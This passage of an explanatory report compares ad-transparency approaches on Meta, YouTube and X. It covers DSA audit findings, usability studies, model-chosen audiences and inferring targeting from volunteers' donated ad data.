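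Facebook also added a tab to the Ad Preferences page. One part named advertisers that had uploaded a list containing the user's details and advertised to it in the past seven days. The other named businesses that had uploaded and shared such a list, along with any advertiser that had used it to show the user an ad in the past 90 days.

Digiday's *Ad buyers see gaps in Facebook’s new ad-transparency tool* noted that users might now see the names of data firms such as LiveRamp and Oracle. This was useful because broker data could still reach Facebook through uploaded lists after partner categories ended. But users can't tell from a firm's name why they are on its list. If a broker uploaded a list of people it believed to have over $3 million, nothing in Thulasi's description suggests that those people would learn about the $3 million. Facebook's explanations in 2018 also named the broker but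 not the attribute.

In February 2023, Meta began including information about its machine learning in its ad explanations. Cai, Shenoy and Gupta, who work at Meta, wrote that the change was based on feedback from users, privacy experts and policy stakeholders. The new explanations separated "Advertiser choices" from "Your activity", which listed topics the user had engaged with on or off Meta's apps. For example, a user might learn that they had interacted with ads about travel. Gizmodo's *Want to Know Why You're Seeing Those Facebook Ads?* pointed out that users still could not see which pages had led to a topic, or how long they had spent on those pages.

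Gizmodo's reporter had not yet received the update, but the existing explanations were more revealing than those of 2018. According to the explanation for a pharmaceutical company's ad, Meta had put the reporter in a category for household incomes in the top 25% of their ZIP code, which the reporter said was untrue. A Tread could have revealed the same label. The reporter learned about it only because a drug company had chosen that category and won an auction, whereas a transparency provider could have checked every income category available to advertisers.

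### The Digital Services Act and the 2026 audit

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. Article 26 requires platforms to give users "meaningful information", directly accessible from each ad, about the main parameters that determined who would see it. Article 39 requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to keep a public repository of ads, including the main parameters used to target or exclude particular groups. *A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026) examines how four platforms carried out the Act's advertising rules.

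Article 26 requires platforms to explain ads, but not to list everything they have recorded about a user. A platform can comply without mentioning a label that no advertiser uses to reach that user.

The audit used explanations collected by Who Targets Me, a browser extension that volunteers install to record the ads they see. All the volunteers were in Germany. To compare platforms, the researchers drew 3,500 explanations from each of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X, covering September 2024 to March 2025. They sorted the statements in these explanations by subject and by whether each gave a specific value, such as an age range, or only a general reason, such as "your activity".

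| Platform | Statements with specific values | Statements about demographics, time or location | Statements about interests or behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 99.6% | 65.5% | 33.2% |
| Facebook | 98.6% | 89.1% | 7.9% |
| X | 76.8% | 68.9% | 9.3% |
| YouTube | 1.1% | 78.2% | 12.7% |

Facebook's 98.6% is less impressive than it looks because most of those statements told people things they already knew, such as their age range and country. The Facebook breakdown by subject is also less reliable than the others because the extension captured only part of the data.

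The score measures how detailed the explanations are, not how complete they are. Unlike Andreou and colleagues, Benzaamia and colleagues did not buy test ads on Meta's platforms, so their figures do not show whether Facebook still omits attributes from its explanations. They found that Facebook, Instagram and X never said whether an advertiser had matched a user by email address, name or phone number.

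The researchers also traced how Facebook's explanations changed, using 38,011 of them from September 2017 to March 2025. They concluded that the 2023 redesign made it clearer whether the advertiser or Meta had made a choice, but that explanations became less specific and included less information about where the data came from. Explanations on Instagram in 2024 and 2025 could still include the degree a user had listed on Facebook.

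YouTube's explanations were much vaguer, and they may also have been incomplete. The researchers set up four profiles with different privacy settings and ran the same 60 searches, such as "Rent a car", on each. Eleven ads appeared on all four profiles. The explanations mentioned search terms on the profile with personalisation and search history switched on, but only the time of day and general location on the others. The researchers had not bought these ads, so the ads could have reached the other profiles for another reason. But the same ads followed the same searches, which makes it more likely that YouTube left something out.

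The public repositories had larger gaps. Meta's repository disclosed only age, gender and location. The researchers matched 580 Facebook and Instagram ads to their repository entries, and none of the 422 interest-based reasons that users had seen appeared there. The researchers then bought a YouTube ad and targeted it only by country, choosing France. Google's repository also listed demographic information and contextual signals as the advertiser's choices.

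Treads would be safer if Meta published the full targeting of every ad in its repository, because participants could then check that a provider had not secretly narrowed an audience to single them out.

### Whether people can find the explanations

In 2019, a marketing consultant told Digiday that most people in her classes on digital marketing and data had not known Facebook's ad preference tools existed. A later survey of American adults, summarised in the National Science Foundation's paper repository, found that people were aware of ad transparency tools but knew little about them and did not use them often.

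In *Characterizing the Usability and Usefulness of U.S. Ad Transparency Systems*, Kevin Bryson and colleagues tested whether Americans could use these tools. According to the University of Chicago, where Bryson is a PhD student, the team began with the 150 most popular web domains and narrowed them to 23 platforms with suitable tools. They took hundreds of screenshots of the settings pages on phones and the web, and had to repeat the work every few weeks because the pages kept changing.

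They then gave four tasks to 200 people who used one of eight apps: find the main page for ad transparency, explore the controls for data from third parties, review the topics the platform had inferred about them, and find the explanation for an ad. Many could not find the main page. Participants also had hundreds of questions that they could not answer using the tools. The university gives no success rates, so it is unclear how common failure was or which platforms did worst.

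*Evaluation of Ad Transparency Systems*, by Bryson, Borem and colleagues, describes an earlier plan for the study, which was to test eight platforms. All eight let users manage the use of third-party data, and six explained individual ads, but only Facebook, Google and LinkedIn showed users the topics inferred about them. The researchers based this on screenshots from August 2022 to October 2023, so the platforms' features may have changed since.

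Treads show the information in users' feeds, so users don't have to find the right settings page. However, they have to know that a provider exists and sign up with it, which may be a bigger obstacle than a confusing menu.

### When a model chooses the audience

Facebook's explanations and Treads both work best when an advertiser picks people by their labels, but Meta increasingly lets advertisers leave that choice to its own models. In *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) study the consequences of this shift. They connect it to Apple's restrictions on tracking, which gave Meta less data about individuals, and to legal settlements over discrimination in job and housing ads, which led Meta to remove targeting options. In 2022, Meta introduced Advantage+ audience, which uses people's past purchases and browsing, along with the behaviour of similar users, to find an audience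 for an ad. The advertiser does not have to specify any interests.

In 2018, models already influenced who saw an ad, through the estimated action rate in Facebook's auction. Suppose an advertiser bids $10 per purchase and targets all adults in the United States. The model predicts a 0.5% chance that one person will buy and a 2% chance that another will. Leaving aside user value, the ad is worth 5 cents in the first person's auction and 20 cents in the second's. If the best rival ad is worth 10 cents in both, only the second person sees the advertiser's ad. "The advertiser wants to reach adults in the United States" is a true explanation, but it applies equally to the first person, who did not see the ad.

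Advertisers' choices explained more about who saw an ad when they chose narrow audiences, but when the audience is very broad, the prediction mostly determines who sees it. Meta tries to describe this prediction with its "Your activity" topics, but Castleman and Korolova note that the topics come from models similar to those that influence ad delivery. The topics are therefore better understood as an approximate account of the decision than as a record of it. Cai and colleagues acknowledged that Meta's ad models use extremely complex inputs and make unintuitive connections.

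To see what users learned in practice, Castleman and Korolova recruited 201 Americans in early 2024 and collected 3,868 of their Facebook ads in three rounds, about a week apart. They first looked at local ads, such as those that gave a local phone number or named a town. The explanations for 67% of these ads contained only generic information, such as the user's age range and that they were in the United States.

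The researchers think Advantage+ is a likely reason for the generic explanations in the American study, though they could not tell which ads had used it. Some of those explanations may instead have come from ads for which the advertiser had chosen a specific town. Benzaamia and colleagues found that for 17% of the Instagram ads they matched, Meta's repository gave a more precise location than the user's explanation did. For one ad aimed at the city of Bielefeld, the explanation mentioned only Germany and the current place of residence on the user's profile, without naming the city.

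The study also tested Meta's "See less" control, which is supposed to reduce ads on a chosen topic. The researchers randomly chose about half the participants and asked them to use it for either parenting or body weight control. They then scored each ad for how closely it related to the topic, counting a partly related ad as half.

| Topic and group | Related ads before | Related ads in the final round |
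|---|---|---|
| Parenting, used "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Parenting, did not | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Body weight control, used "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| Body weight control, did not | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the control was ineffective. That conclusion may be too strong, because people who used "See less" did better than those who did not on both topics, and only 74 people used it, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The increases came partly from the study's design, because the researchers had asked participants who saw no related ads to visit relevant websites, such as those of Pampers and WeightWatchers. Even so, people who asked for fewer ads about body weight saw three times as many as before, and most of the explanations did not help them understand why.

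A Tread would not have helped them either. A provider that selects the label "new parent" can write "Facebook has labelled you a new parent", but it cannot select people whose predicted chance of buying nappies is 2%. It could let Meta's model choose who sees an ad and check which participants received it, but it would not know what reason to give them.

Lookalike audiences are a partial exception. An advertiser gives Meta a list of people, and Meta finds others who resemble them. A provider with a list of subscribers to a debt advice newsletter, for example, could in principle tell participants that Meta considered them similar to those subscribers, but not in what way.

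### What advertisers can still select on Meta

Castleman and Korolova report that Meta removed thousands of targeting categories between 2022 and 2024. In the audit by Benzaamia and colleagues, German users' ad explanations up to March 2025 still mentioned interests, relationship status, education and job titles. Advertisers could also target people who had visited their website, used their app, watched their videos or appeared on an uploaded list.

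It is unclear how many of these targeting options remain in late 2026. The explanations date from March 2025, so they don't reflect anything Meta has withdrawn since, and advertisers in the United States may have had different options from those in Germany. A provider would have to check each label in Meta's advertising tools before planning a campaign and keep checking while it ran, because some labels stopped working partway through the data broker study.

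The remaining labels may also mean more to advertisers than to the people who have them. Researchers who studied Facebook ads before the 2022 American midterm elections found that major political advertisers got around the removal of sensitive categories by using innocuous-looking criteria that closely followed political and racial divides, according to another abstract in the National Science Foundation's repository. A Tread or an ad explanation could show someone that they had such a label, but not which group an advertiser was using it to reach.

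### Inferring the targeting from donated data

*Collaborative Ad Transparency* (Gkiouzepi, Andreou and colleagues, 2023) proposes another independent method, based on the ads people receive in ordinary use. Volunteers install a browser extension that records their ads and copies the attributes on their Ad Preferences page. The researchers then compare the volunteers who received a particular ad with those who did not to infer which attributes the advertiser probably chose.

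The method considers every pair of attributes that all the recipients share. For each pair, it calculates how likely the observed pattern would be if the advertiser had targeted people with both attributes:

likelihood = pʳ × (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ʳ

Here *m* is the number of volunteers who have both attributes, *r* is the number who received the ad, and *p* is the chance that an eligible person receives it, which the researchers assume is the same for everyone. If any recipient lacks one of the attributes, the likelihood is zero.

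Suppose ten volunteers receive an ad, and all ten are interested in travel, tennis and cooking. Among all the volunteers, 40 are interested in both travel and tennis, and 150 in both travel and cooking. If *p* is estimated from the data, it is 10/40 for the first pair and 10/150 for the second. The formula then makes travel and tennis about 1.5 million times as likely as travel and cooking, because if the advertiser had targeted travel and cooking, it would be a remarkable coincidence that all ten recipients also liked tennis.

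The researchers tested the method on 420 volunteers who used Facebook, mostly in Brazil, between November 2018 and March 2019. They bought ads aimed at pairs of interests, so they knew which pair each ad targeted. The method identified the correct pair in 17 of the 45 campaigns that reached at least three volunteers. When an ad reached at least ten volunteers, the method was right 65% of the time.

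These results may be slightly too favorable. In 86 of 1,021 cases, a volunteer received an ad without having both attributes on record, and the researchers added the missing ones by hand, assuming that the extension or Facebook's page had missed them. On the other hand, many of the 322 possible interests overlapped, which made it hard to pick the exact pair.

In simulations, the method was right more than 90% of the time when ten volunteers received the ad. The researchers think much of the gap arose because the volunteers had more attributes than typical users and therefore more in common with one another. They estimate that about 1,000 active volunteers would be enough for most campaigns, which would probably mean recruiting about 2,000.

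| | Treads | Collaborative ad transparency |
|---|---|---|
| What it reveals | Whether a platform has given a participant a certain label | Which labels an advertiser probably chose for a campaign |
| What users provide | A way to reach them with ads, such as liking a page | Their recorded attributes and the ads they see |
| How a platform could hinder it | Reject the ads, close the provider's account or withdraw the label | Block the extension, or hide or falsify the attributes it copies |

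The collaborative method could not have replaced Treads in 2018 because it depends on the attributes that Facebook shows users, and Facebook did not show them broker data. It also requires volunteers to hand over more information. The researchers collected email addresses and Facebook IDs along with people's attributes, some of which were sensitive, whereas a Tread provider does not need to know who has which label.

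Gkiouzepi and colleagues write that Facebook has repeatedly tried to disrupt tools that collect ads from volunteers. They cite ProPublica, which reported that Facebook had moved to block several such tools, including ProPublica's. Facebook offered some researchers a database of political ads, but they could search it only by keyword. Laura Edelson of New York University told ProPublica that researchers could therefore find only ads on subjects they already knew to look for.

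Gkiouzepi and colleagues argue that a platform cannot block collection completely, because the law requires it to mark paid posts and an extension can look for the mark. A Tread provider has no such protection, since it needs the platform to accept its ads.

Donated data may also remain more useful as models take over from advertisers in choosing who sees an ad. If an advertiser selects no attributes, there is no targeting formula to recover, but researchers can still compare the people who received the ad with those who did not. They might find, for example, that an ad open to all adults went mostly to people interested in dieting.
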